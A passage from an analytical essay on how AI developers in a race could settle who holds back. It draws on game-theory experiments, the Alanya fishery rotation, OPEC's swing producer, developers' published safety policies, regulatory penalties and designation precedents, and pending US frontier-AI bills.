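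Heinrich and colleagues had less success with two drivers who meet where a road narrows. Each driver can wait or drive on, and the worst outcome is that both wait. Even over ten rounds with the same partner, only a few pairs took turns, and in those pairs one player had taken the lead. Heinrich and colleagues concluded that this kind of courtesy needs explicit rules.

Developers trying to prevent a disaster could not go through dozens of practice rounds first, so a designator would have to publish the schedule at the start. The schedule may become easier to maintain once people have followed it for a while. *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)* (Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues, 2022) found that people in a repeated volunteer's dilemma came to see their conventions as something they ought to follow. This made them more likely to keep following the conventions when incentives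 changed, especially when the conventions led to equal outcomes and the change was small.

### The fishing places at Alanya

Fishers at Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, developed a rotation that worked outside the laboratory. In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers competed for the best places to set their nets, and the disputes sometimes turned violent. Members of the local cooperative spent roughly ten years experimenting with rules. Fikret Berkes studied the fishery, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom made it widely known in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

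The fishers devised a system in which they listed the usable places every September, spacing them so that one net would not block the fish from the next. They drew lots for starting places. Each day until January, every fisher moved one place to the east. From January to May they moved west, because the fish were by then migrating the other way.

The fishers drew lots for their starting places, but a bad draw mattered little because they moved to a different place each day and the season was long enough for the good and bad days to even out. They also changed direction in January, which gave everyone a similar chance at the migrating fish. A rotation that ignored the migration would have been less fair, even if it gave everyone the same number of days.

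The fishers did most of the monitoring themselves. A fisher whose turn it was at a good place had good reason to arrive early and would notice an intruder at once. The others had reason to take that fisher's side, since they would want the same support when their own turns came. An intruder could therefore expect a confrontation instead of the half share of the catch that players get in the game of Cason and colleagues. If the confrontation was severe enough, keeping to the schedule was the better choice even on a day at a poor place, as it is in chicken.

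### Turns for AI developers

AI developers could take turns pausing the training of their most advanced models or skipping a release. Taking turns to pause training works only if a pause by any one developer would avert the danger. If one of five developers is so far ahead that only its pause would avert the danger, the group is unprotected in the four rounds out of five when another developer pauses.

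Release windows may fit the game better. Suppose outside evaluators can properly test four new models each quarter but not five, and a rushed test could miss a dangerous flaw. One developer then has to wait each quarter, and it doesn't matter which. Rivals can also see a release that breaks the schedule, much as the fishers could see a boat in the wrong place. A training run is easier to hide. But companies that agree on when each may release would have to show that they were not acting like a cartel whose members take turns winning contracts.

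The larger difficulty is that a turn may do lasting damage. A developer that pauses for three months could lose customers, researchers or its lead, and still be behind when the next round begins. If that lasting loss is worth L, the developer complies only while 4 + L is at most 10. A loss of more than 6 would make it race on its turn, even if it knew that racing would cause the disaster.

A's rivals would also fall back on their turns, restoring some of A's position. But this gives A a reason to comply only if it would lose that benefit by refusing. Suppose each rival's pause returns a quarter of L, and all four rivals would abandon the schedule if A skipped its turn. With an 80% chance of each further round, A can expect to recover about 59% of L over the next four rounds. Counting only that recovery, A complies as long as 4 + 0.41L is at most 10, so L can be as high as about 14.6. If the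 chance of each further round is 50%, the limit falls to about 7.8. Lasting losses therefore remove the main advantage of rotation, which was that nobody had to rely on later rounds.

The race could also end partway through a cycle. If one developer won decisively after three rounds, A, B and C would have paused but D and E would not have. Any developer that thought this likely would insist on a late turn. Those drawn to pause early might refuse to join, or drop out after the draw.

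A turn near the end of the race may also cost more than one at the beginning. If the cost of holding back rises by 25% each round, the increase exactly offsets the 20% chance that the race will stop. The order is then fair, because every developer's first turn has the same expected cost of 4. But E's turn, if it comes, costs nearly 9.8, just below the 10 at stake. In the sixth round, holding back would cost 12.2, so A would refuse, as would any developer asked to replace it.

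Shorter turns reduce the advantage of going late. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the race will continue from one quarter to the next, and that a developer's loss from taking a turn is proportional to the turn's length. With three-month turns, A's expected loss is 144% higher than E's. With half-month turns, it is about 16% higher. But a developer could fill a very short pause with work it was going to do anyway, in which case it would lose nothing and no one would be safer.

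To make turns comparable, the designator would have to define them by what a developer gives up as well as by the calendar. A developer gives up more by going a month without large training runs when it is in the middle of one than when it has just finished. If developers could choose their own dates, each would pick a month when it had little to train. If they knew the dates far in advance, they could train more before and after. Limiting each developer's computing power across the whole cycle, with a lower limit during its own turn, would make that harder. The designator could also draw lots for the order before developers had made their training plans, and publish how many turns each had completed, as Riyanto and Roy did for their subjects.

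The schedule also needs a rule for newcomers. If a sixth developer joined the end of the line just before A's second turn, A would pause twice before the newcomer paused once. Putting the newcomer at the front would prevent that, but the newcomer might then stay out of the agreement and race.

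## Letting the order of moves decide

A rotation spreads the burden of holding back over many rounds. Within a single round, the order in which developers choose can also settle who holds back. A developer can commit to race before the others choose, which pushes the burden onto them. It can instead accept the burden by holding back first as an example. It can also speak first and name who should hold back. The speaker gives up nothing by doing this, but the named developer may not listen.

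### Committing first to race

Suppose the five developers in the running example choose in alphabetical order. Everyone sees each choice, and nobody can reverse one. With k = 1, the outcome is easiest to find by working backward from the last choice. If the first four have all raced, E gets 6 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it holds back. D can foresee this, so it races and gets 10. A, B and C race for the same reason.

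With k = 2, D and E hold back. Once A, B and C have raced, D knows that E will hold back if D does, because E will then be pivotal. If D races, E can't prevent the disaster alone and will race too. D therefore gets 6 by holding back and 0 by racing. C can foresee this, so C races. For any k, the last k developers to move hold back. An early commitment to race leaves k unchanged and shifts the burden of holding back to later developers.

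Moving in sequence also rules out universal racing as a stable outcome, and it requires less trust. When four developers must hold back at once, each has to think that each of the other three is at least 74% likely to comply. In sequence, only B needs that much confidence. C needs 63%, D needs 40%, and E needs none because it can see that the other three have held back.

However, the last developer, E, might refuse to hold back. If holding back cost E 12 instead of 4, E would race whatever happened. With k = 1, D would then hold back in E's place, but only if D knew E's cost. If D thought the cost was still 4, both would race.

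Nobody wants to go last, so without a fixed order the developers will compete to commit early. The traditional advice for chicken is to throw the steering wheel out the window where the other driver can see it. This works unless the other driver does the same. The table shows what happens with k = 1 if some developers have irrevocably committed to racing and the rest randomise.

| Developers committed to racing | Chance of disaster | Each committed developer expects | Each of the others expects |
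|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 8.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | – |

Each of the first four commitments makes the group safer, but the fifth makes the disaster certain. If the last two uncommitted developers commit at the same moment, nobody is left who can hold back.

A designator could prevent this by drawing lots for the order and having each developer declare its choice in turn. Before the draw, each developer's expected payoff would be 9.2, the same as under an even lottery. But the declarations would have to be binding. An AI company that has paid for a data centre has shown that it wants to race, but it can still cancel a training run, so its rivals may wait to see whether it gives way.

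### Speaking first

In *More than words*, Feldhaus and Stauf (2016) tested non-binding announcements in a volunteer's dilemma. One randomly selected player could send the others a message about whether she intended to volunteer. Feldhaus and Stauf argue that a message saying she won't is credible because, if the others believe it, she does best by not volunteering.

The message removes one candidate but doesn't choose among the rest. In the equilibrium that Feldhaus and Stauf expected, the remaining players randomise. In the running example, this is the table row with one committed developer. The speaker's expected payoff rises from 6 to 7.1, but the chance of disaster falls only from 0.32 to 0.29.

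The experiment broadly supported this prediction. Senders took a few rounds to settle on the expected announcement, and subjects departed from their announcements in only 4.5% of cases. Efficiency rose when one player could send a message, but one difference in profits was statistically significant only when Feldhaus and Stauf pooled the rounds with both kinds of message.

Feldhaus and Stauf also discuss a message in which the speaker rules herself out and appoints another player to volunteer. The appointment only creates a focal point, so the other players could ignore it and randomise as before. Feldhaus and Stauf conjecture that players would respect it, because the appointed player expects the same payoff from volunteering as from randomising (6 in the running example).

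That makes speaking first an easy way to designate who yields, but the speaker has a stake in the choice. A would get 10 by naming E, and E could reply by naming A. The developers would need to agree beforehand on who may speak, and if they can agree on that, they could probably agree on a lottery.

### Holding back first

A developer who sets an example by holding back needs others to follow only when k is greater than one. Suppose k = 2 and A publicly holds back before the other four choose. Only one more developer now needs to hold back, so it is no longer stable for all four to race. If they randomise, the chance of disaster is 29%, compared with 48% if all five had randomised. Each of the four expects 6 instead of 3.9, but A expects only about 3.1, because it loses 4 for certain and may still suffer the disaster. Leading is better for A than universal racing, which gives it 0, but worse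 than randomising with the rest. A therefore has reason to set an example only if it is fairly pessimistic about what the others would do otherwise.

People seem reluctant to go first even when they lose very little by it. In the narrow-road game of Heinrich and colleagues, a driver got 20 points by driving on while the other waited, and the one who waited got 10. If both drove, each got 10, and if both waited, each got nothing. A player therefore lost nothing by waiting as long as the other drove, and a pair that took turns would average 15 points each.

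About 90% of the 120 subjects nevertheless drove on in the first round. Of the 48 who kept the same partner for ten rounds, 21 never waited. Heinrich and colleagues classified 13 of the others as leaders, who waited first while expecting their partner to drive, and the remaining 14 as followers. Only two subjects tried to lead in the first round.

Seven of the 24 fixed pairs took turns at some point, but in six pairs both players waited in the same round at least once. The fixed pairs averaged a combined 22.0 points a round, far below the possible 30 and almost the same as the 21.9 for subjects who changed partners every round. In the last round, the fixed pairs scored 23.8 points against 20.0, so ten rounds may have been too few. Leaders said afterwards that they had cared about the other player and about the total payoff, while those who never waited reported more envy.

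Larger groups can be harder to lead if everyone's contribution matters. In a weak-link game, as in the stag hunt, a single holdout spoils the result. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt had one player in a group of four act publicly before the others. Some groups followed the leader and did better, but efficiency stayed low in most groups.

### Saudi Arabia as the swing producer

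OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, relied on one member's restraint for several years. In March 1982, with demand for oil falling, it set a ceiling on its members' total output to support the price. The revised agreement of March 1983 gave the other members quotas and made Saudi Arabia the "swing producer", which would adjust its output to keep the total near the ceiling. In effect, Saudi Arabia chose its output after the other members had chosen theirs.

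Saudi Arabia produced nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981, about 5 million in 1983 and 3.4 million in 1985. In the summer of 1985 its output fell to little more than 2 million. Meanwhile, several other OPEC members exceeded their quotas or offered disguised discounts, and producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Norway, increased their output. Saudi Arabia's output fell partly because it cut production deliberately and partly because it kept to the official price and lost customers while others undercut it.

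By 1985, Saudi Arabia's oil income was less than a third of what it had been in 1981. It warned the other OPEC members that it would not go on this way, and in the second half of the year it began to sell oil on terms that guaranteed refiners a profit. Its output rose, and in December OPEC announced that it would defend its market share. Oil prices fell from above $25 a barrel to around $10 by mid-1986. Later that year the members agreed to new cuts, and Saudi Arabia took a fixed quota like the others.

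Saudi Arabia's position resembled E's in the sequence, except that its cost had no fixed limit. Every barrel that another producer added increased the amount Saudi Arabia had to withhold. In the running example, E holds back at a cost of 4 but would refuse once the cost passed 10. A designator that leaves the last mover to make up any shortfall should therefore limit how much the others can add to that shortfall. OPEC could recover from a price collapse and negotiate again, but developers might not get a second chance.

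### A designated first stopper

Each developer moves once in the sequential version of the running example, but in a real race, a company that is still developing can stop tomorrow instead of today. Fudenberg and Koh model that choice for two firms.

Both firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, but those profits shrink while its rival continues. A disaster could wipe out both firms' profits. Its hazard, or likelihood per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears only once both firms have stopped. The order of moves determines which firm stops first.

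A firm that develops for a moment longer raises its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. It gains by continuing as long as the percentage increase exceeds the hazard. The increase is usually larger when the two firms are level than when the rival is far behind, which gives two limits on how far the race can go:

- The race continues at least until the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start.
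- It goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival were frozen level with it. This is the ceiling.

The firms stay within the ceiling because each can see what the other does. If one stops there, the other has no reason to continue, so each firm can stop safely and gains by doing so.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a growing prize according to their relative technology. With one set of the values they use, a firm level with its rival raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 by continuing. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so the ceiling is where

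0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.8, which means t = ln 4 / 0.4 ≈ 3.5.

The lower limit is about 1.9. If the technology were twice as dangerous from the start, the ceiling would fall to about 1.7.

Several outcomes can be stable within these limits. To prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists, Fudenberg and Koh designate one firm to stop first. That firm chooses the date it likes best, knowing how its rival will respond, and the rival waits for it. Neither firm gains by deviating, so the designation needs no enforcement.

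Being designated is a disadvantage if the firms stop at different times, because the second to stop earns more. In the example, they stop at different times only when profits depend heavily on which firm is ahead. The designated firm then stops early, and its rival also stops before the ceiling because it gains less from extending its lead. When relative position matters less, the designated firm waits until the ceiling and both stop together, so the designator's choice makes no difference.

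### When news of a stop travels slowly

A rival may not notice at once that a firm has stopped, and an announcement is weak evidence if training can continue in private. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps developing, the hazard continues and the stopped firm falls behind. Past the ceiling, the firms are in what economists call a war of attrition, in which each wants both to stop but would rather the other stopped first.

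Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a race between two firms in which the ceiling has already been reached and the disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average. If both firms stop immediately, each gets a value of 10 times its current profit, compared with about 1.2 times if both race until the disaster.

When detection is fast, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 times the average delay, and each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time that both hold out. Neither can therefore gain by holding out much longer than one average delay. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the race overshoots the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the delay, if detection is fast enough and profits and risk meet some conditions. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could thus reduce the danger by shortening the delay.

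If detection is slow enough, the firms may never stop racing. In the example, this becomes possible when the average delay exceeds 15 units, or 15 times the expected time to disaster. Stopping first is then worse than racing to the end, even against a rival that would stop as soon as it found out. Disaster is certain if each firm expects the other to race, although they may still be able to stop together. Fifteen units is a long delay, but the limit is shorter for firms that are more impatient or gain more from racing.

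### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh assume there is some chance that each firm is like this, and call a firm that isn't rational. A rational firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or the two can stop on an agreed date. If they agree on a date, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

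In the same example, with an average delay of two units, their formulas give three ranges for the chance that the rival is rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms can stop on a common date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above about 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. If the chance is 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4% of the time.

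The figures are low because the disaster in the example is so close and a joint stop is so valuable. They don't indicate how much trust AI companies need.

Faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. They can stop on a common date if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither will stop on that date, and both keep racing until the disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

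A designator can use this to choose between an agreed date and an order of moves. In the example, a common date requires less trust when the average detection delay is longer than about 1.1 units. With faster detection, naming one firm to stop first and letting the other follow is better.

Fudenberg and Koh extend the ceiling result to more than two firms, but not the results on delay or doubt. They explain that each firm that stops at the ceiling knows the remaining firms will see it and stop in turn, until the last has no reason to continue. Doubt would probably do more harm in a larger group, since one firm that never stops is enough for the risk to continue. The model also doesn't let firms restart after stopping, as a real AI company could.

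### Developers' own rules about their rivals

Some AI companies have published rules about what they will do if a rival is ahead or if rivals are less careful. These rules could settle the order of moves without a designator if they are compatible.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

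OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), leaves the promise out of a newer statement, *Our principles*. He expects periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but doesn't say who would wait for whom. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it hasn't clearly revoked the promise.

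If all five developers followed the Charter's rule, the four behind would stop and the leader would continue. That could ease the pressure on the leader to hurry, but where the leader alone determines the risk, the wrong developers would be stopping. The rule also depends on how each developer judges its rivals. A and B would both stop if each thought the other was ahead and careful, but neither would stop if each thought itself ahead or thought the other careless.

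Anthropic used to have a rule that did not depend on its rivals' progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before a model reached the next capability level.

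Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

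Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has also adopted commitments aimed at following the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

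The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements on the capabilities of the company's own models. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. If every developer had this rule, the most advanced would usually reach a threshold first, so the rule would tend to designate the leader to yield.

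But a less careful rival can weaken it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

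The table compares the rules in three situations.

| Situation | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is about to build AGI | OpenAI stops competing and assists | OpenAI keeps its own safeguards | No promise to yield |
| A careless rival releases a high-risk system | No promise to yield | OpenAI may relax its requirements | No promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations |
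| All relevant rivals are following strict standards | No promise to yield | OpenAI keeps its own safeguards | Anthropic aims to follow them too |

Only the Charter designates a particular developer to yield to a rival, and its standing is doubtful. When a careless rival is in front, which is the dangerous case, no developer has to yield under any of the rules. This is reasonable if one company's restraint can't reduce the risk. But in many-player chicken, a developer needs to hold back because the others won't, so a promise to hold back only when they do has the condition backwards.

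Even if everyone must stop, five developers that each waited for the other four would wait forever. They would need different rules: developer A could promise to stop on a certain date, B to stop once A had, C to stop once A and B had, and so on. Somebody would still have to persuade A to go first. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in September 2026 to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety.

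## When a regulator names the developers

A government could order developer A to hold back first without having to persuade it, inspect A to see whether it complied, and penalise it for racing. A lottery or a published schedule can also assign A to hold back, but neither provides a way to enforce this if A refuses.

An order also settles who is entitled to name the developers. If a regulator publishes the order, all five developers can see it and know that the others have seen it. The order could therefore change behaviour even without a penalty, as the focal-point theory of law predicts. But the regulator needs authority over the developer it names, and a regulator in country X would not have authority over D.

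### How large a penalty

In the running example, a named developer that is certain to be pivotal needs no penalty, but it may need one if its cost is higher or if it doubts that its own choice matters. Let c be the cost of holding back, π the developer's chance of being pivotal, and d the chance that the regulator detects and punishes racing. The developer complies if the penalty F satisfies

F > (c − 10π) / d.

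The penalty has to exceed the figure in the table.

| Cost of holding back | Chance of being pivotal | Penalty if racing is always punished | Penalty if it is punished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | none | none |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| 12 | 0% | 12 | 24 |

A developer may doubt that it is pivotal because it expects other named developers to refuse, or because it expects somebody else to step in if it races. A penalty of more than 4 that is certain to be applied solves both problems, with the usual drawbacks, because holding back is then best whatever the others do. A smaller penalty still reduces how much the developers need to trust each other. When four must hold back, a certain penalty of 2 lowers the trust that each needs in each of the others from 74% to 58%.

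The regulator has to collect the penalty before the disaster, because afterwards the developer may be unable to pay and there may be nobody left to collect it. A daily fine for racing, or a deposit that the developer forfeits if it races, would work better than liability for the damage.

Existing fines vary widely. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows at most $1 million per violation. A company spending $10 billion on AI over three years spends that much in less than three hours. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

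### What the regulator needs to know

A regulator can demand information that rivals would not give one another, such as test results and training plans. It needs this information to catch a developer that races in secret and to decide which developers to name, particularly if only the leader's restraint affects the risk.

A regulator with a legal right to information may still be unable to use it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, acknowledges the old objection that regulators often lack the knowledge to make complicated trade-offs well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed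 its deadline, so the requirement would hold only when CAISI's staff could keep up. But the institute thinks that, with roughly five leading developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

Companies may also resist. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing in a federal draft from June 2026 could put trade secrets at risk.

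### Thresholds and orders

A law can name developers by setting a threshold, which covers every company that crosses it, or by letting an authority issue an order to a particular company. The EU's AI Act does both. The table also includes the US law that the Financial Stability Oversight Council used to name four financial companies.

| Law | Criterion | Procedure | Right of challenge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
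| EU AI Act, threshold | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks | Provider can argue that its model is an exception, then go to the EU courts | Duties began in August 2025 and Commission enforcement in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Commission decision | Model with equivalent capabilities or impact | Commission acts on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | Provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, or go to the EU courts | In force |
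| California's SB 53 | Developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Automatic | Developer can dispute its coverage if the state sues | In force since January 2026 |
| US Dodd–Frank Act, section 113 | Financial company, other than a bank, that could threaten US financial stability | Two-thirds vote of the Council, including the Treasury secretary | Hearing, then a federal court | In force, but all four designations have ended |

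The AI laws give the companies they cover extra duties but do not require any of them to develop more slowly. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. SB 53 requires the largest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). Smaller developers have lighter duties even if they cross the computing threshold, because the California and New York laws apply a revenue test only to "large" frontier developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). California is still working out how to implement its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

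The European Commission can go further in one respect, by requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it is not designed to make one developer pause so that its rivals can safely continue.

Thresholds are poorly suited to that purpose anyway, because they don't fix how many developers are named. With the original invented chip counts for the five developers, a regulator that sets the threshold at 500,000 chips names only B. At 350,000 it names A and B, and at 100,000 it names all five. Suppose the regulator chose 500,000 because one developer was enough. If A then bought just over 100,000 more chips, it would be named too. A and B would then be in two-player chicken, or, if the penalty were large enough, both would hold back and the group would waste 4.

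A threshold can also become outdated. In the original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "very large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the category by splitting itself up. But a newcomer with little revenue could build a dangerous model and still fall outside it. The responsible official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not cover a smaller developer that had found a cheaper way to train.

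An order can name exactly k developers, including the leader if that is the one that matters. The authority must then explain its choice. In June 2026, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied in an export-control decision on frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five senators complained about unpredictable federal responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A developer that cannot tell why it was named, or whether a rival will be named next week, has little reason to treat the order as settled.

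### Four companies that did not stay named

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is the best test so far of whether a government can name individual companies and make the designations last. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

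The Council combined a threshold with individual decisions. It first shortlisted companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and passed one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion of debt. It then examined the shortlisted companies one at a time and named four.

| Company | Named | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council released it after it sold most of its business |
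| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal court struck down the designation; the government dropped its appeal in January 2018 |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council released it by six votes to three |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council released it after a new review |

GE Capital's case is the most encouraging. Its parent company announced in 2015 that it would sell most of the business, partly to escape the designation. By the time the Council lifted it, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. It had lost the trait that had led to its designation, and because that trait was a source of the danger, the financial system was probably safer.

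An AI developer could respond in the same way if the regulator had named it for a danger it could fix, such as weak security, but it would have nothing to fix if the regulator had picked it by lottery from five equally dangerous developers.

MetLife sued instead. The court held that the Council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty. It also faulted the Council for assuming that others would suffer large losses without estimating them, and for ignoring what the designation would cost MetLife. The ruling came 15 months after the designation.

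An AI developer could make similar arguments. If a regulator chose A from five similar developers, A could correctly say that nothing distinguished it from the other four. Unless the law explicitly authorised the lottery or rotation, a court might well find the order arbitrary. The regulator might also have to estimate how much each developer would lose by holding back.

A court case could restart the race. If a judge suspended the order to A while the case went on, the other four might keep racing, believing that A was still holding back. The regulator could avoid this by naming a replacement as soon as a court suspended an order, but then every named developer would have a reason to sue, because winning a suspension would save it 4.

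The other two endings had more to do with a change of government. President Trump took office in January 2017 and ordered a review of how the Council named companies. AIG had become smaller and simpler since the crisis, but the three members who voted against releasing it had all taken office under the previous president. Prudential had more total assets when the Council released it than when it was named. The Council cited new analysis of what would happen if Prudential failed, as well as changes at the company and in its supervision. The new government also dropped the MetLife appeal, so no higher court decided whether the first ruling was correct.

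Regulators also named the companies before settling what the companies had to do. The Federal Reserve proposed special standards for the insurers in 2016 but never completed them. AIG therefore spent about four years under designation, and Prudential about five, without some of the main consequences that designation was meant to have.

The comparison with AI is limited because the Council meant to name every company that met its standard, and none of the four was supposed to hold back so that the others could take more risks. But its record suggests that a designation is easier to defend when the company can see what would end it. A developer that expects the next government to end its designation would also have reason to delay costly changes until the election.

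### What the proposals in Congress would allow

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Under any of them, the government could therefore make one developer withhold a model while others released theirs, but only on the grounds that the model was dangerous. If five models were equally dangerous, the same reasoning would apply to all five.

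The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator slow a particular developer. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. Under the draft's wording, each company would specify its bounds, so CAISI might be able to insist on a tighter limit for A than for E. CAISI would presumably have to justify the difference by pointing to A's models, which it could do if A were far ahead.

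*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost immediately, but that most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a developer in an emergency but could not set the pace of development.

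In September, Senator Adam Schiff called for a law requiring independent monitors at all AI companies, not only those that volunteered, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). On 3 December he announced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A regulator could refuse A's model and approve B's, which would be enough if the danger came from releases, but A could go on training. In the earlier example, where evaluators have time for only four models a quarter, a licensing queue would make the fifth developer wait. However, that developer might simply be the last to apply, so developers would have a new reason to hurry.

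The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its supporters. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block one developer's dangerous model, but the bill would give it little basis for telling that developer to slow its research.

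Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, sets out five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- pacing the frontier

Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely. The essay follows a September essay that proposed coordinating the pace, and says Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards the new principles.

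A speed limit would presumably apply to every developer, so it would not name one of them. Only a developer close to the limit would have to slow down, and those behind could continue until they reached it. This suits a race in which the leader determines the risk. If another developer took the lead, the burden of slowing down would shift to it automatically.

A common limit suits the running example less well. If all five developers are at the limit and k = 1, each holds back and gets 6, for a total of 30, compared with 46 if a lottery names one. The waste may be worth accepting, since a common limit still averts the disaster if one developer disobeys, and nobody can complain of being singled out.

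A speed limit also requires a way to measure speed, and a separate bill would provide information for that without slowing anyone. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses. More than one government could then name developers, but a floor is safer than the earlier conflict between a regulator and a summit, in which each told the developers it had not named that they could race. If the federal government names A and a state names B, both have to hold back, which wastes 4 when k = 1 but does not leave both racing.

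### Who writes the rules

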